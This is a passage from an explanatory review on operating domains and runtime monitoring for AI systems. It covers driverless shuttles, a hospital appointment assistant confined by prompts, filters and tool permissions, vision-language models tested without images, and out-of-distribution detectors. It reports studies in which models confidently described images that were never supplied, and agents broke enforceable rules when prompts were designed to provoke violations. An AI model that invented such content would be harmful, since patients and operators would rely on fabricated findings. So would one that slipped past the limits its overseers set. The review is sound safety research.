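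Five of the eight limits depend on perception, or on something perception can't reliably supply, which weakens the protection they offer. Suppose that in dense fog, the shuttle's software misses one pedestrian in ten, and its fog monitor fails one time in ten. If these failures were independent, both would happen in 1% of encounters with pedestrians in fog. If both programs use the same camera and the same patches of fog cause both to fail, the rate could be as high as 10%. At 10%, the monitor would fail every time the software missed a pedestrian.

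Engineers can reduce this dependence by using other instruments, such as a roadside fog sensor, or by replacing a condition that is hard to measure with a stricter one that is easy to measure. For example, the operator could replace "no ice" with "air temperature above 4°C for the past 12 hours", which needs only a thermometer. The shuttle would then stay in its depot on many cold, dry days when it could have run safely.

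ISO's *Road Vehicles* (2023), the published version of ISO 34503, excludes monitoring requirements from its scope, so it doesn't specify how good the measurements must be. The draft says developers should define conditions in a way that lets the vehicle be aware of them. But a manufacturer could write "no ice" in the approved format, and the standard wouldn't specify how often the vehicle must recognise ice.

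Some limits are hard to write down. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) points out that the boundaries of a system's ODD don't always match the boundaries of the data on which its learned components work. A person in a carnival costume on a clear, dry afternoon breaks none of the shuttle's eight limits, but may look unlike anyone in the training images. Engineers often use machine learning because they can't fully specify the situations a component must handle, so they struggle to specify its limits too.

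### A hospital appointment assistant

A hospital might want to use an assistant built on a general language model only for appointments. Patients log in, and the assistant can look up, book, move or cancel their appointments and answer practical questions, such as where to park. It must not give medical advice. The hospital has four common ways to enforce these limits.

The simplest way to restrict a general language model to a domain is a system prompt, a set of instructions the developer puts before the conversation. A clinic's system prompt might include an instruction to discuss only appointments. The model processes these instructions as text, along with the patient's messages. They make some replies much more likely than others but don't make any reply impossible.

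A hospital that uses a language model to handle appointments can add a topic filter, usually another model that classifies each message as allowed or not. "Can I move my scan to Thursday?" is easy to classify. "Can I eat before my scan?" is a practical question about an appointment, but the answer might be different for a patient with diabetes. "My chest has hurt since this morning, can I come in sooner?" is a request to move an appointment, and possibly an emergency. *OffTopicEval* (2025) found that even the strongest models it tested were far from reliable at accepting allowed requests and refusing the rest.

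The hospital can also limit retrieval to its own approved leaflets, and ordinary code can enforce that limit exactly. But if a patient asks about a drug that no leaflet mentions, the model may still answer from what it learned about medicine during training, because the limit applies only to what it can look up.

Tool permissions control what the assistant can do. Suppose the model asks to cancel appointment $a$ during session $s$. Before carrying out the request, the booking software can apply a rule such as:

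$$\text{allow} \iff \text{owner}(a) = \text{patient}(s)\ \text{and}\ \text{start}(a) > \text{now}$$

The cancellation fails if the appointment belongs to someone else or has already started, whatever the model wrote and however cleverly the patient phrased the request. The hospital can also leave out a tool entirely, such as one for changing prescriptions. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) uses similar reasoning to argue that an agent may work with a lot of autonomy if it can't alter any official record.

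### Why code can enforce permissions but not topics

The cancellation rule works like the shuttle's clock. It compares fields in a database and gives the same answer every time, and every cancellation has to pass through the booking software. A topic filter is closer to the shuttle's fog monitor, because it has to interpret what a message means and can misinterpret it for the same reasons as the assistant. There are endless ways to phrase a medical question, and the hospital's own staff might disagree about whether the question on eating before a scan is one of them.

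A strict limit can still be impossible to enforce exactly. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, distinguish hard constraints, which a system must satisfy, from soft ones, which allow discretion. "Never give medical advice" is a hard constraint, but deciding whether a reply breaks it requires judging what the reply means.

Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, sorted the safety and security rules for three simulated agents by whether ordinary code could enforce them. Code could enforce 42 of 51 rules for an airline agent, 17 of 18 for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for an assistant that works with medical records. Most of these enforceable rules needed only a simple check on a tool request. The rules that code couldn't enforce included remaining neutral in tone, not making up information, and deciding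 whether a customer had "explicitly" asked for compensation.

The medical assistant most closely matches the hospital example, and it has the lowest share of enforceable rules. That share is also the least certain, because Hong and colleagues generated the medical rules with language models. They did not implement ten of the 34 rules because these required medical expertise, such as knowing which dosage units suit which drug.

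They then compared rules written only in the system prompt with rules enforced by code. With the prompt alone, GPT-5, an OpenAI model since replaced by newer ones, broke at least one enforceable rule in 20% of airline tasks and 23% of medical-records tasks. In medical tasks designed to provoke violations, the figure was 62%. With the code in place, it was necessarily zero because the software rejected every forbidden request. The agents didn't become less useful. The medical assistant's success rate rose from 59% to 67%, perhaps because each rejection came with an explanation that the model could use to try something else.

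Developers can sometimes make a vague rule enforceable by changing it, as the shuttle operator did when it replaced a condition about ice with one about temperature. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the airline's compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but it would also deny compensation to a customer who writes "I'd like my money back".

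Exact enforcement also has limits. If a patient has two appointments and the assistant cancels the wrong one, the ownership rule allows it. Permissions also don't prevent harm from what the assistant says. Air Canada's chatbot misled Jake Moffatt without changing any record, and a hospital assistant could tell a patient with chest pain that they can wait until Thursday. The hospital could restrict the assistant to prewritten replies, but would lose most of the benefit of using a language model.

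An appointment assistant's fallback also needs more thought than a vehicle's. A stopped shuttle is usually safer than a moving one that can't detect its surroundings. But if an assistant stops helping someone with chest pain by replying "I can only help with appointments", the patient may be no safer. A better minimal risk condition would be to tell the patient to call emergency services and transfer the conversation to staff.

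An operating domain is easier to specify and enforce when an agent's scope is narrow, even without sensors. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and found five with checkable rules that applied across an agent's tasks, all for agents with a specific job. None of the 55 benchmarks for general-purpose agents had such rules, probably because it is so hard to write a specification for a general system.

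### An ODD for agents as a certified set

Researchers have tried to extend ODDs to AI systems in general. In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, Khlaaf (2023) argued that nobody can assess a general model's risks across every possible use, and noted that aviation regulators likewise certify particular aircraft designs, not "generic" vehicles. Khlaaf proposed describing each use by its application, the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm could arise, the protected characteristics of those affected (such as race or disability) and the assets at stake. This description resembles a medical device's statement of intended use and is a good checklist for finding hazards, but it doesn't give software a boundary to check while the system is running.

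Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose something closer to a vehicle's ODD. They take the set of all situations an agent could reach and define its ODD as a certified subset, in which it is authorised to act. The subset has five dimensions:

- physical, such as the layout of rooms and obstacles
- perceptual, such as working sensors and adequate visibility
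- contextual, such as the time of day and how many people are present
- governance, such as who authorised the action
- social, such as privacy and restricted roles

While the agent runs, software estimates the current situation and checks whether it is inside the operating domain. The software also adjusts how much autonomy the agent has, which tools it may use and how long it may continue before a checkpoint. If the situation leaves the domain, the software restricts the plan, hands control to a person or triggers a minimal risk condition.

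In their example, a caregiver asks a care-home robot to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The robot may still use a dim corridor if it moves slowly. The hospital assistant would fit this scheme less well. Its governance checks could be exact, but the physical dimension would barely apply, and judging a social situation from a patient's messages would raise the problem of topics again.

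Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that the five dimensions may interact, but treat them as "independently certifiable". This makes testing more practical. With ten possible conditions on each dimension, testing each dimension separately takes 50 checks instead of the 100,000 needed to test every combination.

The assumption fails if taken literally, because whether one condition is safe often depends on another. ISO's vehicle may travel at 70 km/h on dry roads and 40 km/h in rain, which separate limits on rain and speed can't express. Allowing rain and speeds up to 70 would permit 70 in the rain. Allowing rain but capping speed at 40 would be safe, but would slow the vehicle down on dry days. Prohibiting operation in rain would take it off the road whenever it rained. The dim corridor poses the same problem because the robot's safe speed depends on how well it can see. Bensalem and colleagues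 handle that case with a conditional speed limit, which is sensible, but someone then has to certify the combination of light and speed. Developers can safely keep the dimensions separate only by choosing limits strict enough for the worst combination.

The measurements aren't independent either. A dirty camera lens could spoil the robot's estimates of obstacles, visibility and the number of people present at once. This is dangerous when developers rely on one check to catch what another has missed, as with the shuttle's fog monitor. It doesn't necessarily make errors more common overall. If each of five checks is wrong 2% of the time, the chance that at least one is wrong can't exceed 10%, however the errors are related.

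The ODD check is the middle one of three layers in the proposal. An earlier layer checks the plan against the user's intentions and the rules, and a later one controls the robot's movements. Here Bensalem and colleagues don't assume independence. If the layers do their jobs with probabilities $p_U$, $p_O$ and $p_F$, then

$$P(\text{safe}) \geq p_U + p_O + p_F - 2$$

With the paper's illustrative values of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.92 for the three layers, the probability of safe operation is at least 0.77, even if the layers share a language model and tend to fail together. The paper also offers a tighter formula, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together, and presents it as another lower bound. This appears to be a mistake, because with three layers that formula gives an upper bound. In the paper's example it gives 0.830, while the full calculation from the same failure rates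 gives 0.826. A developer who used the formula could overstate the system's safety.

Even the valid bound requires probabilities that nobody yet knows how to estimate well for language model agents, because each step in a conversation depends on the earlier ones. Bensalem and colleagues add that a developer who replaces the underlying model has to estimate these probabilities again from new runs. If a hospital's supplier updates the model every few months, the certificate might not stay valid for long.

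## Experiments on whether models use their sensor input

A camera can make a system more reliable only if the system's output depends on what the camera records. Researchers test this by removing the image, degrading it with fog or blur, or replacing it with one that calls for a different answer, while keeping everything else the same. A system that relies on its camera should decline to answer or become much less accurate without an image, and it should change its answer when the scene changes in a way that affects the correct answer.

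The results can be hard to interpret. A model that is as accurate in fog as in clear weather may recognise foggy scenes well, or it may be answering from the wording of the question. An answer that stays the same when the image is swapped is also ambiguous, because two different scans can have the same right answer to a question such as "Is the liver normal?" In *Beyond Accuracy*, Zafar, Murali and Vashist (2026) asked three versions of a general-purpose VLM medical questions with the right image, a plain grey one and an image from another question. The version trained on medical images was the most accurate, at 58.8%, but swapping the image changed only 39.8% of its answers. Zafar and colleagues' conclusion that the model ignored the image for the other 60% is therefore too strong.

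A paired test avoids this problem. In *Same Reward, Different Skills*, Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026) ask a model the same question about two images with different right answers, and give credit only if it gets both right. In one pair of plots, the model must find the x-coordinate of the lowest labelled point, which is at (−1, −1) in the first plot and (6, −1) in the second. A model that ignores the image gives the same answer twice, so it always fails. Without images, Google's Gemma 3 kept about three quarters of its accuracy on ordinary questions but scored zero on paired questions about plots.

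*Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses a similar design, in which a model that always gives the same answer to the same question gets exactly 50% without the image. Of the four models it could compare cleanly, three scored 30 to 36 percentage points higher with the real images, so they clearly use them. The fourth, LLaVA, gained about 4 points, which could be chance, so it may hardly use the images.

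### Answers about images that weren't there

For *Mirage*, released in March 2026, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues wrote 200 questions about images in 20 categories, such as what type of fracture an X-ray shows. They sent the questions without the images to leading models of the time, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, the models confidently described the absent image more than 60% of the time. The researchers call this a mirage. When they added a common instruction to rely on the visual evidence, the rate rose to between 90% and 100% for most models.

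The descriptions were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro read out a Texas licence plate and counted 98 people in a crowd. When asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle.

Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of medical image, again without attaching anything. The prompt stated that there was one attachment, so the test simulated a failed upload. Invented diagnoses of disease, including heart attacks and melanoma, together outnumbered "normal" results and refusals. Models detected a missing image more often in consumer chat apps than through developer interfaces, but mentioning an attachment removed most of that difference.

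The 60% figure probably includes some answers that weren't descriptions. GPT-5, the judge, counted an answer as a mirage if it neither mentioned the missing image nor showed uncertainty, so a confident one-word guess would count.

Models newer than those in the study still often fail to point out that an image is missing. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, tested 28 models, including GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 and Claude Opus 5.5, on questions about laboratory data. When they removed the images, the models said that something was missing in only 9.2% of answers (0 to 51%, depending on the model). The prompt asked for an answer, so some models may have detected that the image was missing and guessed anyway. The figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often these models would make up the contents of a missing image in ordinary use.

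A wrong image can cause the same failure as a missing one. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models with unrelated pictures, blank images and random noise, and found mirage rates of 57% to 75%. In a hospital, a model could write a fluent report on another patient's scan.

### The mirage score

Asadi and colleagues also measured how much of a model's benchmark accuracy survives without images. Their mirage score is

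$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}} \times 100\%$$

On MicroVQA, a microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly without images (456 of 1,042) and 61.5% with them. Its mirage score, the share of its accuracy that it kept without images, is therefore about 71%. Across six benchmarks, four leading models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images.

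This ratio gives credit for lucky guesses. Suppose a model gets 50% of yes/no questions right by guessing and 60% right with images. Its mirage score is 83%, although it knew nothing without the images. Ye and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the accuracy $c$ expected from guessing:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

In the yes/no example, $\rho$ is zero. If each MicroVQA question has five options, guessing gets 20% right, and the correction lowers GPT-5.1's score from 71% to 57%. The correction can also separate benchmarks with similar uncorrected ratios. For a small VLM that Ye and colleagues tested, the ratios on two benchmarks were 0.83 and 0.85 before correction and 0.27 and 0.66 after it.

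The results of both versions depend on the benchmark as well as the model. In *Mirage*, average scores for individual benchmarks ran from 60% to 99%. *KMMMU* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash's score on a multi-subject Korean benchmark fell from 45.2% to 20.4% without images, which gives a mirage score of only 45%. The share of questions that need an image also depends on the definition. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) puts it at 22.5% or 54.8% for the same benchmark, depending on how many of three models must answer correctly with the image and fail without it.

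In *Mirage*, Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, small by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading image-reading models they compared it with, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Although the model can't read X-rays, it had learned which answers tend to go with which questions. The radiologists had not had 100,000 practice questions from the same source. A high score on ReXVQA is therefore poor evidence of skill at reading X-rays, but the result doesn't show that the other models ignored the images.

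A high mirage score doesn't show that a model ignores its images. A doctor who knows a patient's age and symptoms can often guess what a scan will show, and may still read the scan carefully. To see what images add, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without them. On the 428 questions left in MMMU-Pro, a benchmark of college-level subjects, GPT-5.1 got 67.1% right with images. This is strong evidence that it used them, since it had failed all of those questions without them. On the 240 questions left in MicroVQA, it got 15.4%, which is no better than guessing among five options. The filtering probably left harder questions, but the contrast suggests that the same model can use images well in one field and badly in another.

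Benchmark developers often look for questions that a model can answer without the image by telling it that the image is missing and asking it to guess. GPT-5.1 did worse in most categories under that instruction than when Asadi and colleagues left the image out without telling it. Nobody has fully explained the difference, but it means that this kind of screening misses some of those questions.

### Why training lets a model ignore its images

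Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the usual training objective, which rewards a model for assigning high probability to the right answer. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores images. The difference in their average losses is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{text}} - \mathcal{L}_{\text{best}} = I(A; V \mid Q)$$

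The right-hand side is the information that the image $V$ adds about the answer $A$ once the question $Q$ is known. Suppose the answer to a question is "yes" for 99% of training images, and the image always determines the answer. Ignoring the image adds about 0.08 bits to the average loss per question, compared with 1 bit if the answers were evenly split. Training therefore does little to make the model use the image. Ordinary training data also contain no missing or mismatched images, so a model never learns how to handle them.

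Ye and colleagues trained vision-language models on geometry problems with every diagram replaced by a grey rectangle, then tested them with the real diagrams. A 3-billion-parameter model still made about half the improvement it would have made with real training images, and a 7-billion-parameter model made nearly four fifths.

Different training data can change this. When Ye and colleagues trained the larger model on plots where it could not guess the answer from the question, its accuracy at finding the right point rose from 42.5% to 87.5%. Ahmed and colleagues paired each question separately with its proper image, a blank image and two wrong images, and trained models to decline to answer in the last three cases. Mirage rates fell from 45–88% to 3–18%. Most of the remaining failures involved wrong images of the right kind, such as another patient's X-ray. The training also made models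 refuse some valid images. One model refused between 3.5% and 25% of them across four training runs, and a hospital would probably find the upper end hard to accept.

### Questions about driving

*Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, January 2025) introduced DriveBench, one of the first large tests of driving VLMs. The researchers asked 12 VLMs questions about road scenes, using clean images, 15 kinds of degraded image and completely black ones. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, answered 59.0% of the multiple-choice perception questions correctly with the clean images and 59.5% with the black ones. Degrading the images made people much less accurate but hardly affected most of the models.

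The questions made guessing too easy because they often stated which camera had recorded a vehicle and where it appeared in the picture, which hints at where the vehicle is going. But some models clearly depended on the images. The largest version of Qwen2-VL, a Chinese open-weight model, fell from 60.0% to 23.5% when given black images, which is worse than guessing among three options.

Xie and colleagues also found that models seldom mentioned a degraded image unless the question did. The models may still be able to detect the degradation. *The RoboSense Challenge* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 competition that included a driving track based on DriveBench. The organisers' baseline model scored 81.7% on questions about the corruption itself, but its final score for the track was 43.5 out of 100. The winning team reached 61.0 by combining several models and training them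 on degraded images, among other changes.

Mammen, Mammen and colleagues repeated this kind of test with five newer models in October 2026 (*Towards Reliable Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*). They added artificial glare, fog, motion blur and lens obstructions to images from four driving datasets. The table gives accuracy on two of the datasets, with clean images and with glare. DrivingVQA uses French driving-theory questions, and NuScenes-QA has questions about the objects in a street scene.

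| Model | DrivingVQA, clean | DrivingVQA, glare | NuScenes-QA, clean | NuScenes-QA, glare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 55.8% | 56.4% | 42.1% | 29.5% |
| Gemma4-E4B | 55.2% | 54.7% | 38.0% | 29.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 53.8% | 52.8% | 44.5% | 37.2% |
| DriveFusionQA-4B | 50.4% | 50.9% | 35.3% | 36.4% |
| Alpamayo-1.5-10B | 45.5% | 45.0% | 50.0% | 45.1% |

The drops in performance on NuScenes-QA show that glare hurt the models, but they are also evidence that four of the five models were using the images. The flat results on DrivingVQA are harder to interpret because those questions depend partly on knowing the rules of the road. The models may have answered mostly from that knowledge, and the study did not test them with the images removed to check.

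Confidence was the larger problem. On NuScenes-QA, the average gap between Qwen3.5's confidence and its accuracy grew from 49.5 points with clean images to 63.4 with glare. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence stayed almost level, at about 92% and 93%, while its accuracy fell by nearly 13 points. A fallback triggered by low confidence would rarely have activated.

*Do VLMs Really Look at the Road?* (Gangisetty, Singh and Jawahar, November 2026) presents a broader diagnostic test, with 520 images and 26,788 yes-or-no question–answer pairs. The researchers ran it on six open models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. When they replaced the image with a blank, models often still gave confident driving advice, though they sometimes refused.

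For the weather test, Gangisetty and colleagues added fog, rain or snow to clear scenes without changing anything else. On average, the models changed 29% of their answers, from 13% for Moondream to 39% for PaliGemma. A perfect model would score below 100%, because many answers should stay the same. Fog, for example, is a reason to turn on the headlights but doesn't change whether the traffic light is red. The score also counts any changed answer, right or wrong. PaliGemma changed its answers most but was right on only 67% of all the bad-weather questions, compared with 78% for the most accurate model. Moondream's low score is more worrying because it fits the model's tendency to say "yes" to unnecessary precautions, which largely explains why it was right only 37% of the time on clear daytime scenes.

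In the negation test, the models answered the same questions with "not" added. In the bad-weather category, where guessing would score 50%, five of the six models scored between 37% and 52%, and the sixth, Qwen2.5-VL, scored 73%. The models were much more consistent when the wording changed but the meaning didn't. This is a failure to understand language, so a better camera would not fix it.

### From answering questions to steering

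All these driving tests are seriously limited as evidence about driverless cars, because the models only answered questions and, apart from GPT-4o, most were small open models. Nobody has published comparable tests of the software in a Waymo taxi, which also has lidar, radar, a map and a separate check on its planned path.

*Does Visual Information Play a Decisive Role in Vision-Language-Action Model Driving Behavior?* (He, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested a driving model that receives a front-camera image and three seconds of the car's own motion. The researchers removed the image, replaced it with noise or scrambled its parts. In the first set of tests, they compared the model's planned path with a recorded drive. A model can do well on such a test without seeing the road, because a car that has been going straight at a steady speed usually continues to do so. The second set used a simulator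 in which the car's actions affected what happened next. The model's dependence on its camera differed between the two sets. Some changes to the image hardly affected its driving, while others had a large effect on safety.

Another driving model relied less on data about the car's motion. *GWMDriveVLA* (2026) reports that removing this data lowered the model's driving score by only 0.6 points from 86.8. Changing the component that turns the model's internal state into a path had a much larger effect. One alternative lowered the score by 13.5 points and increased the loss from blurred images by 23.3 points. A model's resistance to blur therefore depends on more than the part that processes the image.

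*Pictura* (2026) describes a driving model that does use its cameras. The test removes one nearby road user from the scene and measures how much the probability of braking changes. For the camera-only model, the change was largest for road users in plain view, shrank as they became more hidden, and reached zero when they were completely out of sight. A comparison model that directly received the positions of all road users still reacted to hidden ones. In simulated driving, the camera-only model learned to be cautious at blind corners.

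Better use of the same kind of sensor can also prevent crashes. Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano (2026), in *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking*, added a simple rule-based emergency brake to a learned driving model. The brake relied on cameras, as the driving model did. In 150 simulated scenes, the average number with an at-fault collision fell from 34 to 11.

### How dedicated perception fails

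Driverless cars mostly find other road users with dedicated detectors, which output a list of objects. These detectors aren't given a question, so they can't guess an answer from its wording. Given a black image, a detector will normally report nothing, whereas a VLM may describe a street. Reporting nothing isn't safe either, because the planning software receives the same empty list when the road is clear.

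Dedicated detectors therefore tend to have the opposite weakness to the VLMs that ignored their images, because they depend so closely on the sensor data that small changes in it can make them less accurate. One track of the RoboSense Challenge tested lidar detectors with the lidar mounted in positions they had not trained on. Kong and colleagues report that the baseline scored 0.605 and the winner 0.784 on a standard scale from 0 to 1, which rewards finding objects and penalises false detections. Another track took detectors trained on data from cars and moved them to drones and four-legged robots. The winning detector scored 64.2 out of 100 for finding cars when its estimated box had to overlap the true one by 50%, but only 25.4 when the required overlap was 70%. It often found a car's approximate location but not its exact position or size, which a vehicle needs to judge whether it can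 pass.

Bad weather and faulty sensors cause similar problems. According to Kong and colleagues, an earlier competition in 2024 showed that leading driving-perception models were vulnerable to common image corruptions and sensor failures. NHTSA reviewed Tesla crashes in glare and airborne dust, which suggest that such failures also occur on public roads. Unfamiliar objects are a separate problem, because a detector that learned a fixed list of categories has no label for an overturned trailer and may miss or mislabel it even in perfect light.

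Adding lidar or radar to a camera helps when the new sensor fails under different conditions from the camera. Lidar supplies its own light, so it works at night, and low sun affects it less than a camera. It also detects solid objects in the road that software can't identify. But fog scatters its pulses. Radar works much better in fog, though it produces a coarser picture of the scene.

The benefit also depends on how the software combines the sensors. As a hypothetical example, suppose a camera and a radar each miss 10% of obstacles and each raise a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, independently of each other. If the car brakes when either reports an obstacle, it misses 1% of obstacles and brakes needlessly in about 2% of empty scenes. If it brakes only when both report one, it almost never brakes needlessly but misses 19% of obstacles, nearly twice as many as with either sensor alone.

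Many systems learn from data how to combine their sensors, so they can have the problem that Ahmed and colleagues described. If the camera is enough in nearly all the training scenes, learning to use the radar improves the software's performance very little, and the software may hardly use the radar when the camera fails. A developer can test whether a car uses all its sensors by switching off each one in turn, including in fog and glare, and measuring how the driving changes.

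## Experiments on recognising the edge of a domain

A fallback, such as a safe stop or a transfer to hospital staff, helps only if something triggers it in time. Where a map or a clock can't trigger it, the system has to recognise from its own input that it has left its domain. Without such a check, software that screens photographs of the back of the eye may output a probability of disease even when given a picture of the outside of the eye or a chest X-ray (*A Comparative Study of Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026).

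### From a score to an alarm

For images, the usual approach is out-of-distribution detection, which looks for inputs unlike the model's training data. Software gives each input a score designed to be higher the less the input resembles that data. Developers choose a threshold, often from the scores of normal inputs. When an input scores above the threshold, the software raises an alarm and the fallback takes over.

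The score can come from the image alone. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* tests a monitor for software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. The monitor measures each picture's brightness, saturation, amount of edges and entropy (roughly, how varied its pixels are). It rejects the picture if any of these four values is extreme compared with the training images. Other scores use the model's internal activity or its confidence. Using confidence takes little computation, but it can be uninformative. When Mammen and colleagues added glare to street scenes, Qwen3.5's confidence hardly changed.

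The unfamiliarity of an input doesn't reliably predict whether the model will make a mistake. The runway software may find a runway in an unfamiliar picture and miss one in a picture much like its training images. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches* therefore uses separate monitors for breaches of the written operating conditions, unfamiliar images and signs that the model is making a mistake.

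### Measuring a detector

Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal input scores higher than a randomly chosen normal one:

$$\text{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{abnormal}} > s_{\text{normal}})$$

Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one, so *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) also reports the false-alarm rate at 95% detection (FPR95). This is the share of normal inputs that raise an alarm when the threshold is set to catch 95% of abnormal ones, and it is about 95% for a detector that guesses.

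A detector can have a high AUROC but a poor FPR95. Suppose it separates 90% of abnormal images perfectly but can't tell the other 10% from normal ones. Its AUROC is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.95. To catch 95% of the abnormal images, it must catch half of the difficult ones, and the threshold that does so also flags half of all normal images, so its FPR95 is 50%.

Some papers define FPR95 the other way round. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026) defines it as the share of abnormal inputs accepted when 95% of normal inputs are accepted. An FPR95 of 20% then means that 20% of abnormal inputs are missed, not that 20% of normal inputs raise false alarms.

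### Obvious and subtle outsiders

Results depend heavily on how much the abnormal inputs differ from normal ones. *A Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Framework for Brain Tumor MRI Classification* (2026) reports 99% accuracy for a check that blocks unsuitable images from reaching a tumour classifier. The check made one mistake on a test of 50 brain MRI images and 50 other images, such as photographs and X-rays. With samples this small, a detector with a true error rate of 6% would get 50 images in a row right about one time in 20. The test was also easy because it left out brain CT scans and damaged MRI images, which a hospital is probably more likely to submit by mistake than photographs.

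*Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) is much harder. It takes its outsiders from the validation set of ImageNet-1k, a standard photo collection, so they come from the same source as the normal images. None of the 21 detectors it tested achieved an FPR95 below 64.4% with any model. That is poor under either definition, since the detector rejects nearly two thirds of normal images or accepts nearly two thirds of outsiders. The model that performed best on other test sets averaged 21.2% on those and 65.0% on this one.

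Those other test sets were also flawed. Cleaning 11 of them lowered the average FPR95 from 22.6% to 12.2%, so nearly half of the apparent error came from the test data. Published figures may therefore understate how well detectors handle obvious outsiders and provide little evidence about how they handle subtle ones.

The runway experiment measured whether monitors catch the software's actual mistakes. The software was wrong on 20.2% of 2,212 simulated images. With all three monitors running, the system rejected 40.8% of all images, made up of 9.7% that the software got wrong and 31.1% that it got right. The monitors caught about half of the mistakes, but only about one rejection in four was correct, compared with one in five if images were rejected at random.

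The monitor of the model's internal activity did better on its own, with 38% of its alarms correct, though it caught only a fifth of the mistakes. This measure understates how well the monitor of operating conditions works, because that monitor is meant to reject an approach at the wrong angle even if the software finds the runway.

The image monitor was also uneven on degraded images. It rejected nearly every image with mild random noise, although the runway software was still right on about two thirds of them. With moderate frosted-glass blur, it caught only about one in six of the software's mistakes.

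### When departures are rare

Even a good monitor can produce mostly false alarms if departures are rare. Suppose a monitor detects 95% of departures and raises a false alarm on 5% of normal frames, and that 1 frame in 10,000 is outside the domain. A million frames then contain 100 departures, of which the monitor catches 95. The other 999,900 frames produce 49,995 false alarms. The chance that an alarm is correct is

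$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.0001}{0.95 \times 0.0001 + 0.05 \times 0.9999} \approx 0.0019$$

or about 1 in 530. At ten frames a second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average, and a car that stopped each time would be useless. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

Test sets rarely show this problem, because failures are probably far more common in them than in ordinary driving. *TRIM* (2026) evaluates a monitor for lidar-based object detection on 6,019 frames from nuScenes, a public driving dataset, and labels 918 of them (15.25%) as errors. At that error rate, 77% of the alarms from the hypothetical monitor above would be correct.

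### Combining frames over time

Fog or snow usually lasts for many frames, so a monitor can wait for more evidence. Suppose the car responds only after three alarms in a row. If mistakes in successive frames were independent, the false-alarm rate would fall from 5% to 0.0125%, while detection would fall only from 95% to 86%. About two in five of the alarms the car responded to would be correct.

But successive frames look alike, so an error on one frame tends to repeat on the next. If one false alarm in five came from something that stayed in view, such as an unusual shadow, about 1% of normal three-frame sequences would still trigger a response. Only about 1 alarm in 120 would then be correct.

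A method called CUSUM (cumulative sum) adds up evidence without requiring a fixed number of alarms. It keeps a running total:

$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(x_t)}{f(x_t)}\right)$$

Here $f(x_t)$ is the probability of the current measurement in normal conditions and $g(x_t)$ is its probability after a change. Normal measurements tend to bring the total back to zero, while abnormal ones raise it until it crosses a threshold.

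Nobody knows in advance what every departure will look like. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to software that predicts how road users will move. The monitor took 8.2 steps to detect a change when it was given $g$ and 12.4 when it wasn't. Without $g$, its AUROC also fell from 0.95 to 0.895, but its false-alarm rate stayed stable. If each step lasted a tenth of a second, a car at 50 km/h would travel about 11 metres before the alarm with $g$ and 17 metres without it.

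### Chatbots and off-topic questions

A chatbot with one job should answer questions about that job and decline the rest. *OffTopicEval*, released in September 2025, tested whether 20 open-weight models do this. The researchers used system prompts to turn each model into 21 single-purpose agents, including a bank helper and a medical scheduler. The prompts listed allowed and forbidden behaviour, gave examples and supplied a reply for out-of-scope questions.

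The off-topic questions were 3,351 items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects such as astronomy and law. Another language model reworded each question to look like part of the agent's job, without changing the underlying problem. For instance, a probability question about coloured balls might become one about patients missing appointments. Most of these questions are harmless, so the test measures whether developers can confine an agent to its job, not how much damage the agent does outside that job.

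*OffTopicEval* combines the share of on-topic questions an agent accepts, $A$, with the average share of plain and reworded off-topic questions it refuses, $R$:

$$\text{score} = \frac{2AR}{A + R}$$

In English, Qwen-3 235B accepted 99.05% of on-topic questions and refused 99.32% of plain off-topic ones, but only 28.70% of reworded off-topic ones. Its average refusal rate is 64.01%, so its score is 2 × 99.05 × 64.01 / (99.05 + 64.01) = 77.77. The score is this high even though the model answered about seven in ten of the reworded questions.

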